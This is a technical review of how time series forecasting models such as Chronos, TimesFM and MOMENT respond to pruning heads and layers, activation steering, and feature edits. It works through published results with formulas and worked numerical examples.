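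Heads@1pp, the measure used to decide how many heads to remove, is the smallest number of heads that a layer must keep for the model's error to stay within 1% of the original. Suppose a layer has 16 heads and the intact model's error, measured by MASE, is 0.800. If keeping three heads gives 0.807, a rise of 0.9%, and keeping two gives 0.812, a rise of 1.5%, then heads@1pp is 3 and the other 13 can be removed. The limit applies to one layer at a time, so removing heads from several layers together can raise the error by more than 1%.

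| Model | Removed | Rise in MASE | Rise in CRPS | Dataset combinations with lower MASE, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% of heads, 2 MLP blocks | 6.12% | 5.86% | 12 |
| Toto | 29% of heads | 3.54% | 3.60% | 30 |
| Toto | 29% of heads, 1 MLP block | 8.54% | 8.73% | 13 |
| Toto | 43% of heads | 10.10% | 9.97% | 14 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% of heads, 6 MLP blocks | 4.24% | 0.19% | 27 |
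| Chronos-Bolt | 42% of heads, 6 MLP blocks | 10.71% | 6.42% | 11 |

The TimesFM edit removes about 90 of the model's 320 heads, all from layers 7 to 13, and eliminates layers 10 and 11 entirely. In Toto, removing one MLP block reduced accuracy more than removing the roughly 42 heads before it. These results are averages, and on at least 52 of the 97 combinations the TimesFM edit raised MASE by 5% or more. The results also depend on the error measure. Removing 29% of Toto's heads cut a normalised root-mean-squared error by 38% even though MASE rose, perhaps because the edit eliminated a few very large errors, which count heavily once squared.

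The reported loss of accuracy may be somewhat too low. Ranking heads by stable rank needs no data, but Bao and colleagues used the GIFT-Eval test set to choose the cut-offs and which end of the ranking to remove heads from, and then scored the edited models on the same set. The ranking does seem to help, though. When they used it to remove 51% of TimesFM's heads, forecasts for strongly seasonal examples still kept their cycle. When they removed the same number of heads at random from the same layers, the example forecasts failed.

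Another way to find dispensable heads is to measure how much each one adds. *Less is More* (2025) divides the size of a head's output by the size of the residual stream it adds to, and averages this ratio over a dataset. Some heads in forecasting models barely change the stream. Chronos had fewer of these than smaller versions of Moirai and Time-MoE, another foundation model, so a bigger model doesn't always have more dispensable heads.

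### Copying from the context

Researchers may remove heads to compress a model or to get rid of a fault. The best-studied candidate for such a fault is context parroting, in which a model finds an earlier stretch of the history that resembles the latest one and repeats what came next. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) turned this into a forecasting method that finds the earlier run of D values most similar to the last D values and copies what followed. For example, with the history 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 and D = 2, the method matches the final 2, 3 to the same pair near the start and forecasts 2, 1, 2, 3.

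Sharp heads are well suited to copying. Bao and colleagues plotted how the attention weights of heads in the Chronos decoder shift during a forecast. In some sharp heads, the focus moves forward one step through the history with each forecast step, as it would if the head were copying an earlier stretch. Removing diffuse heads left the copying intact, while removing a single sharp head could stop it.

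But the resulting forecasts were no better. Removing one sharp head made the forecast lose its structure in two examples, a monthly series from the M4 competition and a chaotic system. On a weekly series from the ETT data, it took removing six heads, or 4% of the total. Bao and colleagues plotted these examples but gave no average over many series, so we don't know how often such a removal leaves a usable forecast.

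A standard test for copying heads in language models would probably miss most of the sharp heads in Chronos. The test identifies induction heads, which respond to a repeated token by predicting whatever followed it last time. Bao and colleagues gave Chronos a random sequence of 32 tokens repeated four times and found that 12 of its 144 heads behaved this way. Ten heads counted as sharp, and only two of those were also induction heads, though the counts depend on the thresholds. A small version of Chronos-Bolt behaved differently on a chaotic series. It copied the history poorly but repeated its own earlier output, and many of its sharp heads stayed fixed on one point in the past.

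Copying is often a good way to forecast. Zhang and Gilpin compared their copying method with six foundation models on 135 chaotic systems, giving each a history of 512 steps. Copying had the lowest error, and Chronos was the best of the transformers, which they attribute to its frequent copying. The method also did well on real electrocardiograms, where its mean absolute error over 50 steps was 0.624, compared with 0.684 for Moirai, the best foundation model on that task, and 0.873 for Chronos. However, Moirai beat it on turbulence, and Chronos beat it when the history was short. Copying also assumes that the process behind the series isn't changing, which is false for a city whose load grows every month.

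Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, give three examples that show both sides of this in Chronos:

- The first series is a plain sine wave. Chronos puts its weight on the matching point in each earlier cycle, and its forecast is almost indistinguishable from the truth. Chronos-Bolt, which spreads its weight more evenly, makes small errors.
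- In the second, the waves grow until the middle of the history and then shrink. Chronos matches the latest small waves to the small waves at the start, copies what came next, and forecasts growth when the waves should keep shrinking. Chronos-Bolt gets this roughly right.
- In the third, the waves only shrink, so there is no earlier growth to copy. Chronos now puts its weight on recent values and gets the trend right.

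Deleting a copying head to repair the second forecast would put the first at risk. Chronos can evidently follow a shrinking wave when it has nothing misleading to copy, as in the third example, so it might also do so on the second series after losing a sharp head. None of these experiments tests this, and the failed forecasts in the tests by Bao and colleagues suggest that it might not.

### Seasonality bias

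The other fault that Bao and colleagues link to particular heads is seasonality bias, the tendency to forecast a single repeating cycle even when the history is more complicated. They attribute it to how settings such as patch size interact with the history. Yu and colleagues show how this can happen. Hourly load repeats every 24 steps, but when a model cuts it into patches of 16, the sequence of patches repeats only every 48 steps. The cycle is therefore distorted before any head processes it. Larger patches also hide fast cycles. When a series combined a slow wave with a fast one, Chronos-Bolt with 16-step patches followed the slow wave and largely missed the fast one.

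There is less evidence linking individual heads to this bias than to parroting. Keeping the heads with favourable stable ranks preserved the cycle in a forecast, and removing sharp heads could destroy it, so heads help to produce cycles, whether right or wrong. But Bao and colleagues give no example in which removing a head replaced a wrong cycle with the right one.

They treat mean regression, where the forecast flattens at an average, as a special case of the same bias. Chronos produced such a forecast on daily solar data. It stayed flat both when they removed the most diffuse heads and when they removed one sharp head.

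Yu and colleagues attribute much of this flattening to training. If a series jumps at random between 0 and 1, a model trained on squared error minimizes its error by forecasting near 0.5, and TimesFM does roughly that. This training shapes all the weights, so there may be no single head whose removal would prevent the flattening.

### Removing blocks of similar layers

Michał Wiliński and colleagues took out larger pieces in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*. They looked for runs of neighbouring layers with nearly the same activations. For activation matrices X and Y from two layers, their similarity score was

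CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

which ranges from 0 to 1. They picked out the blocks of high similarity by eye, kept the first and last layer of each, and zeroed the weights of the layers between. In Chronos-Large, they found four blocks, and pruning all of them removes 13 of the encoder's 24 layers. They then scored the model on 27 datasets without any retraining. Some of the MASE results are:

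| Dataset | Intact | Block 2 pruned (3 layers) | All blocks pruned (13 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT electricity load | 0.627 | 0.697 | 1.281 |
| Australian electricity demand | 1.427 | 1.372 | 2.593 |
| Monthly tourism | 1.746 | 1.613 | 2.970 |
| ETTm | 0.716 | 0.864 | 0.978 |
| M4, yearly series | 3.559 | 3.495 | 3.359 |
| Exchange rates | 2.310 | 2.061 | 1.713 |

Pruning only the second block improved MASE on 18 of the 27 datasets, but it raised the error by 21% on ETTm and by 11% on ERCOT. Pruning all four blocks made results worse on 22 datasets and doubled the error on ERCOT.

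The five datasets that improved were exchange rates, car parts and three collections of yearly series. Exchange rates and yearly series have little or no seasonal cycle, while the worst damage was to electricity demand and monthly tourism, which have strong ones. So the pruned layers probably help with seasonal series, even though their activations are much like their neighbours', because layers with a high similarity score can still differ in small ways that matter.

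Wiliński and colleagues also pruned MOMENT-Large and tested it on filling gaps in time series. They report that pruning its third block lowered the mean absolute error on five of nine datasets, though on two of those five the error was unchanged to three decimal places. The error rose by 15% on Electricity and 23% on Traffic. Pruning all three blocks nearly doubled the error on Electricity, from 0.372 to 0.727.

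Fine-tuning seems to repair most of the damage from pruning. After pruning in all three blocks and fine-tuning for forecasting, the model's errors on five of six datasets were within about 3% of those of a fine-tuned intact model, and on the sixth, influenza-like illness, it did better. Memory use fell by more than half. That makes pruning attractive for someone who plans to retrain anyway, but the resulting model reflects the retraining as well as the edit.

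### When other components compensate

Removing a head or layer can look harmless because other components make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and nearly all the direct evidence comes from language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when an attention layer is removed, later layers change what they contribute, which makes the total damage much smaller. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair made up the other 0.3.

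In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe three heads in GPT-2 small that help the model answer "Mary" in a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model's margin in favour of the right name is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads take over. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the two groups' separate effects added together.

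An engineer who tested the eight backups on the intact model could easily conclude that they were useless. Gong and colleagues prove that no measurement of single components in an intact model can distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They instead measure each head's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. With this method, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. This matters for anyone who makes several edits in a row, because a head that was safe to delete earlier may have been the backup for one deleted later.

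The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it was active all along. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false, and varied the main signal for the answer gradually instead of deleting it. Within the normal range, a later component's contribution followed a straight line:

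E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the intact model, which works against the right answer, and +1 once the signal is gone. The contribution rises only because the component no longer counteracts the signal, although the rise looks like a rescue. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

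Ahmad and colleagues also point out that zeroing a component removes a different amount of signal from one input to the next. This could affect Bao and colleagues' forecasting results, because they used zeros throughout. Suppose a head's output is always close to 5 and varies by only 0.1 from series to series. Setting it to zero shifts the residual stream by about 5, while setting it to its average shifts the stream by about 0.1. The head would look essential when zeroed but dispensable when replaced with its average. The larger shift from zeroing could explain some of the damage from removing first and last layers.

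Evidence of self-repair in forecasting models is indirect. In their appendix, Bao and colleagues note that their results agree with *The Hydra Effect* because a few heads are enough to keep a layer working. They did not measure whether the remaining heads contributed more after a removal, so their results could equally mean that the removed heads contributed little in the first place.

The block-pruning results offer a better hint that blocks compensate for each other. On Australian electricity demand, pruning the four blocks of Chronos-Large one at a time changed MASE by −0.010, −0.055, +0.018 and +0.211, which sums to 0.164. Pruning all four together raised it by 1.166, about seven times as much. We would expect this if the blocks compensated for each other, but it isn't proof. The damage could also grow if each missing block pushed the activations in later layers further from those that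 occurred in training, and on the weather dataset the joint damage was smaller than the sum. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring what each remaining block contributes before and after the others are removed.

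## How are forecasts steered by changing activations?

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, with the aim of producing a behaviour the model lacks. Removing a component can't do this, although it can stop an existing behaviour. For example, if a model forecasts a flat load for a growing city, deleting heads is unlikely to make the forecast rise. The hard part of steering is finding the right vector. Researchers have built vectors from synthetic series, stock market crashes, the model's past errors and the features of sparse autoencoders.

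### Finding a direction for trend or periodicity

In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński and colleagues generated many simple series with known properties. Each constant series stayed at a random level between −30 and 30. Each trending series rose or fell by 0.5 to 1 per step. The sine waves had an amplitude of 50 and a period of 128 steps, and some also had a trend.

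The researchers first looked for the places in MOMENT-Large where two kinds of series are easiest to tell apart. For each layer and each patch, they trained a linear classifier and computed Fisher's linear discriminant ratio, which compares the gap between two classes with the spread inside them:

ratio = (μ_s − μ_c)² / (σ_s² + σ_c²)

Here μ_s and σ_s² are the mean and variance of the activations for sine waves, and μ_c and σ_c² are those for constant series. If an activation averages 5 for sine waves and 1 for constant series, with a variance of 2 in each class, the ratio is 16 / 4 = 4. If the variance in each class is 8, the ratio falls to 1.

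Distinguishing a sine wave from a constant series required activations from the whole series, while the first and last patches were enough to distinguish a rising trend from a falling one. No location stood out for separating series by amplitude, perhaps because MOMENT normalises each series first. The researchers rescaled the ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the best location in the model scores 1 even if it separates the classes poorly.

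The steering vectors come from the same kind of comparison. For each layer i, the researchers took the median activations over all the sine waves, M_i,s, and over all the constant series, M_i,c. They subtracted one from the other and added the difference to the hidden state of a new series, at a strength λ:

S_i = M_i,s − M_i,c

h_i ← h_i + λS_i

Suppose a patch's hidden state has only two numbers. Its median is (3, 3) for sine waves and (1, 4) for constant series, so the difference S is (2, −1). If a new constant series has the state (1.2, 3.9), adding S at a strength of 1 changes it to (3.2, 2.9), which is close to the median for sine waves. A strength of 0.1 gives (1.4, 3.8), which is close to the median for constant series. A negative strength reverses the direction of the change, so the same vector could in principle flatten a wave. Using means instead of medians made no notable difference.

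Wiliński and colleagues changed every layer and every token, so the map of ratios did not narrow down the edit. They found that changing a single token did not produce the intended pattern. That makes sense because their formula starts every wave at the same point in its cycle. The vector for each patch therefore represents that patch's place in one particular wave, and changing one patch adds only a piece of that wave. For the same reason, these vectors might fail to add a cycle that has a different period or peaks at a different time.

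### What steering did in MOMENT and Chronos

Starting from a constant series, the researchers steered MOMENT and Chronos to produce a wave, a rising trend or both. They combined the two patterns by blending their steering vectors. A steering strength of 1 worked well for MOMENT, while Chronos needed about 0.1. They recommend staying between 0.1 and 2, because weaker steering often had no visible effect and stronger steering could make the output meaningless.

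A strength of 1 is also a bigger change than the two-number example suggests. The residual stream carries each layer's shift forward, and S₂ already includes much of S₁, so adding both counts the shared part twice. After 24 layers, the total shift could be several times the natural gap between a constant series and a wave.

Nearly all the evidence is plots of synthetic series, and for MOMENT the plots show reconstructions of the input, not forecasts. The requested shape appears in the plots, but Wiliński and colleagues did not measure how closely the new trend matched an intended slope, whether the forecast's uncertainty also changed, or whether steering made any real forecast more accurate. An engineer who wants the forecast of the city's load to rise by 5 megawatts a month would have to find the right λ by trial and error.

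The only test with real data used ECG5000, a collection of heartbeat recordings, and a standard classifier combined with MOMENT. The classifier correctly labelled 30 heartbeats as normal, then labelled all 30 as abnormal after steering towards the abnormal class. This tested classification rather than forecasting, and it was not very demanding. The steering vector is the difference between the two classes that the classifier separates, so a large enough shift would probably change the label even if the result didn't resemble a real abnormal heartbeat. The researchers reported no comparison with a random vector of the same length.

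Wiliński and colleagues also warn that steering could introduce bias. They suggest, for example, using it to adjust a financial forecast after unexpectedly good earnings. The analyst would choose the direction and strength of the adjustment, so the forecast would partly reflect the analyst's opinion while appearing to be the model's.

This kind of steering works better in some forecasters than in others. *EIDOS* (2026) introduces a foundation model trained to predict in its own space of hidden representations. Adding a trend direction to the model's hidden states turned a flat forecast into a steadily rising one, and adding a periodicity direction made the forecast oscillate. The same interventions left forecasts from Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 mostly flat. The directions came from probes, so these two models may not use them to forecast. A different steering strength might also have changed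 their forecasts, since the right strength differed tenfold between MOMENT and Chronos.

### Transplanting a crash

In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) tried to steer forecasts of the NASDAQ-100 stock index towards or away from a crash. They used Toto and four sizes of Chronos, with 128 days of closing values from three calm periods and three crashes (2000, 2008 and 2020) as input. They replaced the activations' mean and standard deviation over time, rather than adding a direction.

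Take a calm period as the target and a crash as the source. At a chosen layer, the method normalises the target's activations A and then gives them the crash's statistics:

Ã = σ_crash · (A − μ_calm) / (σ_calm + ε) + μ_crash

The model does this separately for each number in the hidden state, then continues from the next layer. The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero.

The models forecast a sharp fall after a calm period when researchers inserted activation statistics from a crash, and a milder fall or none after a crash when they inserted statistics from a calm period. Toto's and Chronos's forecasts shifted by similar amounts, and all four sizes of Chronos responded when the 2008 statistics were put into a calm period from 2017. Statistics from 2000 produced steeper falls than those from 2008, and statistics from 2020 produced milder ones.

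In Toto, the method replaces almost everything at that layer. Each Toto token covers 64 steps, so 128 days make only two tokens. Suppose one activation is 0.9 and 1.1 in the two calm tokens, and 6 and 2 in the two crash tokens. The calm values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so they normalise to −1 and +1. Rescaling these to the crash values' mean of 4 and standard deviation of 2 gives 2 and 6, the crash values in reverse order. With only two tokens, every calm pair becomes the crash pair, either in its original order or swapped, and the only information left from the calm period is which of its two values was larger. It is therefore unsurprising that Toto then forecasts as it would after a crash. Chronos uses one token per value, so more of the calm period survives and its results are stronger evidence.

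### A concept of a crash, or just a steep fall?

In a poster, Sanyal and colleagues conclude that these models understand market crashes. They point out that the effect works in both directions, appears in two different architectures and grows with the severity of the crash. Toto's activations for the crashes of 2000 and 2008 were also very similar by layer 11 (cosine similarity 0.97). But its activations for the 2008 crash and the calm period of 2017 were fairly similar there too (0.74).

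The severity test used synthetic prices, which move by a random amount each day and sometimes jump. One setting, s, controlled how severe the crash was. Toto forecast deeper falls as s went from 0.2 to 1 and then to 2. But raising s makes the downward drift steeper, the daily movements larger, and the jumps bigger and more frequent. Based on the formulas, a typical series would fall over the 256 steps by about 5% at s = 0.2, 37% at s = 1 and 77% at s = 2. A model that transferred only the slope of the source series would therefore also forecast deeper falls as s increased, even if it had no concept of a crash.

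The mild result for 2020 has a similar explanation. The period runs from 30 January to 6 June 2020, and the index had recovered from its March fall by the end of it, so the series hardly fell overall.

A better test would use activations from a series that has the statistics of a market crash but isn't one, such as a river whose flow drops as fast and as erratically as the index did in 2008. If those activations produced the same forecast, the effect would come from slope and volatility. Sanyal and colleagues did not run such a test, so their results show that the statistics of activations strongly influence the forecast, but not that the models have learned what a crash is.

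Besides the intended fall, they found that Toto's prediction intervals widened as severity increased, which they treat as appropriate uncertainty about a more extreme event. The widening could also come from the volatile source series, or from activations unlike those in Toto's training. They report no forecast errors for the steered runs and didn't check how often real outcomes fell inside the intervals. Anyone using the method to stress-test a portfolio would need this information.

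### Steering towards what actually happened

*SteerCast* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) changes activations to make forecasts more accurate, rather than to add a chosen pattern. The method relies on a forecaster making similar mistakes after similar histories. For example, if a model has underestimated electricity load after every cold week so far, a correction based on those weeks should help after the next one.

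They start with a model already fine-tuned on the dataset. For each training history x, they let the model predict a continuation ŷ and then run it on two sequences, the history followed by the true continuation y and the history followed by ŷ. The steering vector is the difference between the hidden states at the last token, at every layer:

Δ = h([x; y]) − h([x; ŷ])

The method stores Δ together with a summary of the history, which is the average of the final layer's hidden states over time. For a new history, it finds the k stored histories with the closest summaries and averages their vectors. It then rescales the average to length 1 at each layer and adds it at every step of the forecast:

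h ← h + λα · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The strength λ is 0.01, which isn't comparable with the strengths in MOMENT and Chronos because those vectors were not rescaled. The factor α is a gate that depends on the cosine between the hidden state and Δ. If the cosine is above 0.1, the state already points somewhat in the direction of Δ, and α stays at its minimum of 0.1. If the cosine is −0.5, α rises to about 0.63. Removing the gate raised the error on ETTh2 at 720 steps from 0.745 to 0.920.

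Do and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with TimesFM, Time-MoE and Timer-XL, another foundation model that forecasts step by step. With 512 steps of history for every forecast, steering reduced MSE by 5.1% on average compared with the fine-tuned models. It also beat RAFT, which feeds similar past stretches and what followed them into the forecasting process, by 2.7%. With Time-MoE, steering cut the error on daily US births by 18% but slightly raised it on German weather data. In 3 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the steered model did worse than the unsteered one, each time by less than 1%.

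They also ran the most informative controls of any steering study covered here. On a fixed subset of forecasts over 96 steps, they kept the strength and the gate and changed only where the direction came from:

| Direction added | MSE on ETTh2 | MSE on US births |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.297 | 0.428 |
| From the most similar histories | 0.287 | 0.368 |
| Average over all training histories | 0.291 | 0.412 |
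| Retrieved for a different history | 0.298 | 0.417 |
| Difference between two random predictions | 0.303 | 0.431 |

The change in the last row uses no information about true outcomes, and it made forecasts slightly worse, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to improve them. On ETTh2, the average direction achieved about 60% of the improvement, which suggests that much of the gain comes from correcting an error the model makes almost everywhere. On US births, matching the correction to the history mattered much more.

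It is less clear that the correction has to happen inside the model. In one comparison with steering, Do and colleagues blended the fine-tuned model's forecast with the values that had followed similar histories. Over nine datasets, the blend had an average MSE of 0.613, compared with 0.542 for steering. But the fine-tuned Time-MoE alone averages about 0.583 on the same datasets, so blending made its forecasts worse on average.

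A fairer comparison is with a method that adds to the forecast a fraction of the model's average past error on the same set of similar histories. With the best fraction, this correction gave an MSE of 0.345 on ETTh1, 0.299 on ETTh2 and 0.191 on ETTm2. Steering gave 0.342, 0.290 and 0.191, so its error was at most 3% lower. The comparison can't separate the benefit of working inside the model from the benefits of the gate and the rescaling, as Do and colleagues acknowledge. Someone with access only to a model's output might be able to match steering with a better output correction.

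Steering can increase error when the stored examples fit badly. With the nearest 90% of histories excluded, the steered model's error was 0.9% higher than the unsteered model's on ETTh1 and 2.3% higher on ETTh2. Vectors stored from ETTh1 still helped on ETTh2, but these two datasets contain the same kind of measurements. Nobody has tested vectors from an unrelated field, such as river flow vectors used to correct electricity load forecasts.

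Small pushes also add up over the course of a forecast. Each one has a length of at most about 0.012, but on ETTh1 the steered hidden state differed from the unsteered one by 3% of its length at the first forecast token and by 28% at token 720. In a rough statistical test at the end of the forecast, 93.4% of the steered states lay within the region that covers 95% of the states seen in training, compared with 94.9% of the unsteered ones. This doesn't rule out harm, because a state inside that region can still lead to a bad forecast.

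All these accuracy results are for point forecasts. Do and colleagues did not measure what steering does to prediction intervals, or check whether forecasts for some series became much less accurate even when the dataset's average improved. Storing the examples took 39 gigabytes of memory for Traffic, a dataset with 862 series, though steering made a forecast with Time-MoE take only about 12% longer.

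### Turning single features up or down

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary already has a direction, so an editor can add more of it to the activations and see how the forecast changes. The workshop paper *TimeSAE* did this in MOMENT-1-large. It reports that some features act as "orthogonal control knobs" that shift forecasts predictably and linearly, so doubling the amount added doubles the shift. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) use the same name, *TimeSAE*, for a separate method that explains the predictions of black-box models.

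Two feature directions can be at right angles inside the network and still have overlapping effects on the forecast. Suppose a forecast's slope is 2a + b and its level is a + 3b, where a and b are the strengths of two such features. Increasing either one changes both the slope and the level. To show that each feature controls one property independently, researchers would need to change the features one at a time and measure the slope, level, seasonality and uncertainty each time. The abstract of *TimeSAE* gives neither the size of the forecast shifts nor their effect on other properties.

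The autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activation can also contribute to the shift, as it may have in *Dissecting Chronos*. Adding the feature's direction to the original activation avoids this.

A claim about a particular feature also needs a comparison with other features. Liu and Xie made this comparison for PatchTST, although they deleted features instead of strengthening them. They chose features whose activity followed a physical property, such as how steep a patch was, and paired each with a control feature that was active about as often but followed the property less closely. Among features shared by several variables, deleting the chosen ones moved the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as far as deleting their controls. For features reserved for a single variable, the ratio was 2.97 on ETTh1 but only 1.06 on ETTh2. These ratios measure how far the forecast moved, not whether its slope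 changed as the feature's label would suggest.

Amplifying some features barely changes the forecast, as Yıldırım found with the most active ones in a small PatchTST. Researchers have also amplified features in GraphCast, a weather model, where an edit can affect many variables and places at once.

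## Does knowing where a property is represented show how to edit it?

Wiliński and colleagues steered models with the difference between two sets of activations. This method assumes that a direction that distinguishes two kinds of series will also turn one kind of forecast into the other. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Kang Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how closely reading a property and changing it are related in nine forecasting models. Linear probes could usually read a property such as slope from the hidden state almost perfectly. But the forecasts often responded weakly when that property changed, and editing along a direction taken from a probe had almost no effect.

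### Changing one property at a time

Yang and colleagues generated series from thirteen formulas, which they call laws, such as a straight-line trend, a sine wave, and a process that keeps returning to its mean. For most of their tests, they made pairs of histories with the same random noise but a different value for one parameter. Two trending histories, for example, might have slopes of 0.10 and 0.12 per step. Since nothing else differs, the gap between the two futures shows how much the forecast should change. The histories were 256 steps long for most models, and the forecasts covered 16 steps.

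Accessibility measures how well a linear probe recovers the parameter from the hidden state. It is the probe's correlation with the true value divided by that of an ideal estimator that is also given the law and details such as the noise level. A value near 1 means the probe does about as well as that estimator. Forecast response measures how much of the correct change appears in the forecast when the history changes.

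Ten of the laws have a single parameter to vary. Both measurements were possible for seven of these, which gives 63 combinations of law and model across the nine models tested. The researchers separately scored the three laws that have two or three parameters each. The models were Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, TimesFM-3, Toto 1.0, a small version of Moirai, Time-MoE, Timer-XL, and two that are new here, Sundial and IBM's very small TTM-R2.

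### Scoring a change in a forecast

Let r be the intended change at each step of the horizon and q the change that actually occurs. Yang and colleagues first subtract from each its own average over the horizon, so the scores compare shapes and ignore a constant shift in level. The aligned gain is

g = ⟨q, r⟩ / ‖r‖²

where ⟨q, r⟩ multiplies the two changes step by step and adds up the products, and ‖r‖² is the sum of the squares of r. A gain of 1 means that the forecast moved by the intended amount in the intended shape. A gain of 0 means that none of the intended shape appeared, and a negative gain means that the forecast moved the wrong way.

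A forecast can have a gain of 1 and still contain changes that nobody asked for. The orthogonal error measures these, and the total error measures the whole mismatch:

e_⊥ = ‖q − g·r‖ / ‖r‖

e = ‖q − r‖ / ‖r‖

Because the unwanted part is at right angles to r, the errors combine like the sides of a right triangle:

e² = (g − 1)² + e_⊥²

Suppose the intended change over three steps is (−1, 0, 1) and the realised change is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Both already average zero. The step-by-step products of the two changes sum to 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the squares of the intended change sum to 2, so g = 0.7/2 = 0.35. Subtracting 0.35 times the intended change from the realised change leaves (−0.15, 0.3, −0.15). Dividing the length of this remainder by the length of the intended change gives an orthogonal error of about 0.26. The total error is √((1 − 0.35)² + 0.26²) = 0.70. Most of it comes from the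 change being too small, and the rest from the unintended rise at the second step.

Leaving the forecast unedited gives a total error of exactly 1, so by this measure an edit with an error above 1 is worse than no edit.

### Properties that a probe can read but the forecast misses

Accessibility exceeded 0.95 in 42 of the 63 combinations. Yang and colleagues normalised each model's response by dividing its average gain by that of an ideal forecaster that knows the law and the noise level. The median normalised response was 0.46. Of the 42 combinations with high accessibility, 20 had a normalised response below 0.5, and in five of those 20 the forecast moved the wrong way.

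The results for trend show the gap most clearly:

| Model | Accessibility of slope | Normalised forecast response |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Toto 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

A probe could read the slope about equally well in eight of the models, but their responses ranged from nearly correct to strongly reversed. The three reversed models tended to forecast a fall after a rise, even on ordinary, unaltered histories, and a steeper rise led to a steeper predicted fall. Such a model could forecast a decline in a growing city's load even though a probe would find the growth rate in its activations.

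TimesFM-3 has the opposite pattern. When a history has a steep trend, the model fits a straight line to it, removes the line before the transformer runs, and adds the line's continuation back afterwards. The hidden state then contains almost no trace of the slope, but the forecast still follows it well. Switching this step off returned accessibility to at least 0.998. An engineer who probed only the hidden state could wrongly conclude that steep trends don't affect TimesFM-3's forecasts.

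A model's final step also affects the response. TimesFM 2.5 can produce a median or a mean forecast from the same hidden states. Its gain on trend was 0.92 with the median and 0.65 with the mean, so even knowing the hidden state completely would not be enough to determine how strongly the forecast responds.

Poor forecasting in general doesn't explain the gap. In 49 of the 63 combinations, the model beat a simple baseline in validation tests, but five of those 49 still had a negative gain. The gap also appeared when Yang and colleagues added artificial trends to real data, though it varied widely between datasets. With the strongest trends, the gain was −0.62 on ETTh1, 0.71 on weather data and 0.89 on electricity consumption.

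The centred scores make the models look somewhat worse than they are. When the averages are left in, the median gain from changing the history rises from 0.42 to 0.84, because the models often got the new level roughly right. But they missed how the forecast should change from step to step, which matters most to someone correcting a trend or a cycle.

### Solving for the edit

A weak response could mean that the model's later layers cannot produce the right forecast, or that they could but the hidden state never moves the right way. To find out, Yang and colleagues worked backwards from the desired change:

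1. They ran the model on the first history of a pair and saved the hidden state h at one layer.
2. They computed the Jacobian J, a table of how much each of the 16 forecast values changes when each number in h changes slightly.
3. They solved for the edit v that minimises ‖Jv − r‖² + λ‖v‖², where r is now the full desired change, including any shift in level. The first term makes the predicted change match the desired one, and the second keeps the edit small.
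4. They added αv to h, where α is a step size of at most 1, ran the remaining layers, and divided the resulting forecast change by α.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, and the forecast is a single value that rises by 2 for each unit added to the first and by 1 for each unit added to the second. Then J = (2, 1). To raise the forecast by 5, the editor can add (2, 1), since 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Adding (0, 5) would also work, but (2, 1) is the shortest edit that does. With a very small λ, the solution is almost exactly (2, 1).

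The Jacobian describes only small changes, so the last step runs the real layers. Dividing by α also affects what the results mean. Yang and colleagues chose α on validation data to bring the gain as close to 1 as possible. The median α was 0.58 for trend, 0.19 for wave frequency and 0.11 for the strength of a seasonal pattern. A reported gain of 1 for wave frequency therefore typically means that the forecast moved about a fifth of the requested distance in the right shape. It doesn't show that a full-size edit would work equally well.

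### Edits with and without the answer

The edit v is called the local edit, because it is specific to one series. It requires the desired forecast change, which nobody has for a real series. Yang and colleagues therefore compared it with three others:

- The projected edit keeps only the part of v that lies along a few main directions, which they extracted from the local edits for 16,384 training pairs. It still starts from v, so it also needs the desired change.
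- The deployed edit uses the same directions, but a regression predicts from the unedited hidden state how far to move along each one. For a new series it needs neither the Jacobian nor the desired change.
- The fixed-direction edit moves every series along the average local edit. As a deliberately generous control, it got this average from the test pairs themselves and the correct edit length for each pair.

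The last row of the table gives the response to changing the history without any internal edit. A pair counts as close if its gain is between 0.8 and 1.2, its total error is at most 0.5 and the cosine between the two changes is at least 0.9.

| Edit | Uses the desired change for the test series? | Median gain | Median total error | Pairs that come close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | 1.00 | 0.06 | 100% |
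| Projected | Yes | 0.93 | 0.18 | 88% |
| Deployed | No | 0.58 | 0.68 | 21% |
| Fixed direction | Yes, for the average direction and the length | 0.23 | 1.06 | 3% |
| None, history changed | No | 0.42 | 1.06 | 8% |

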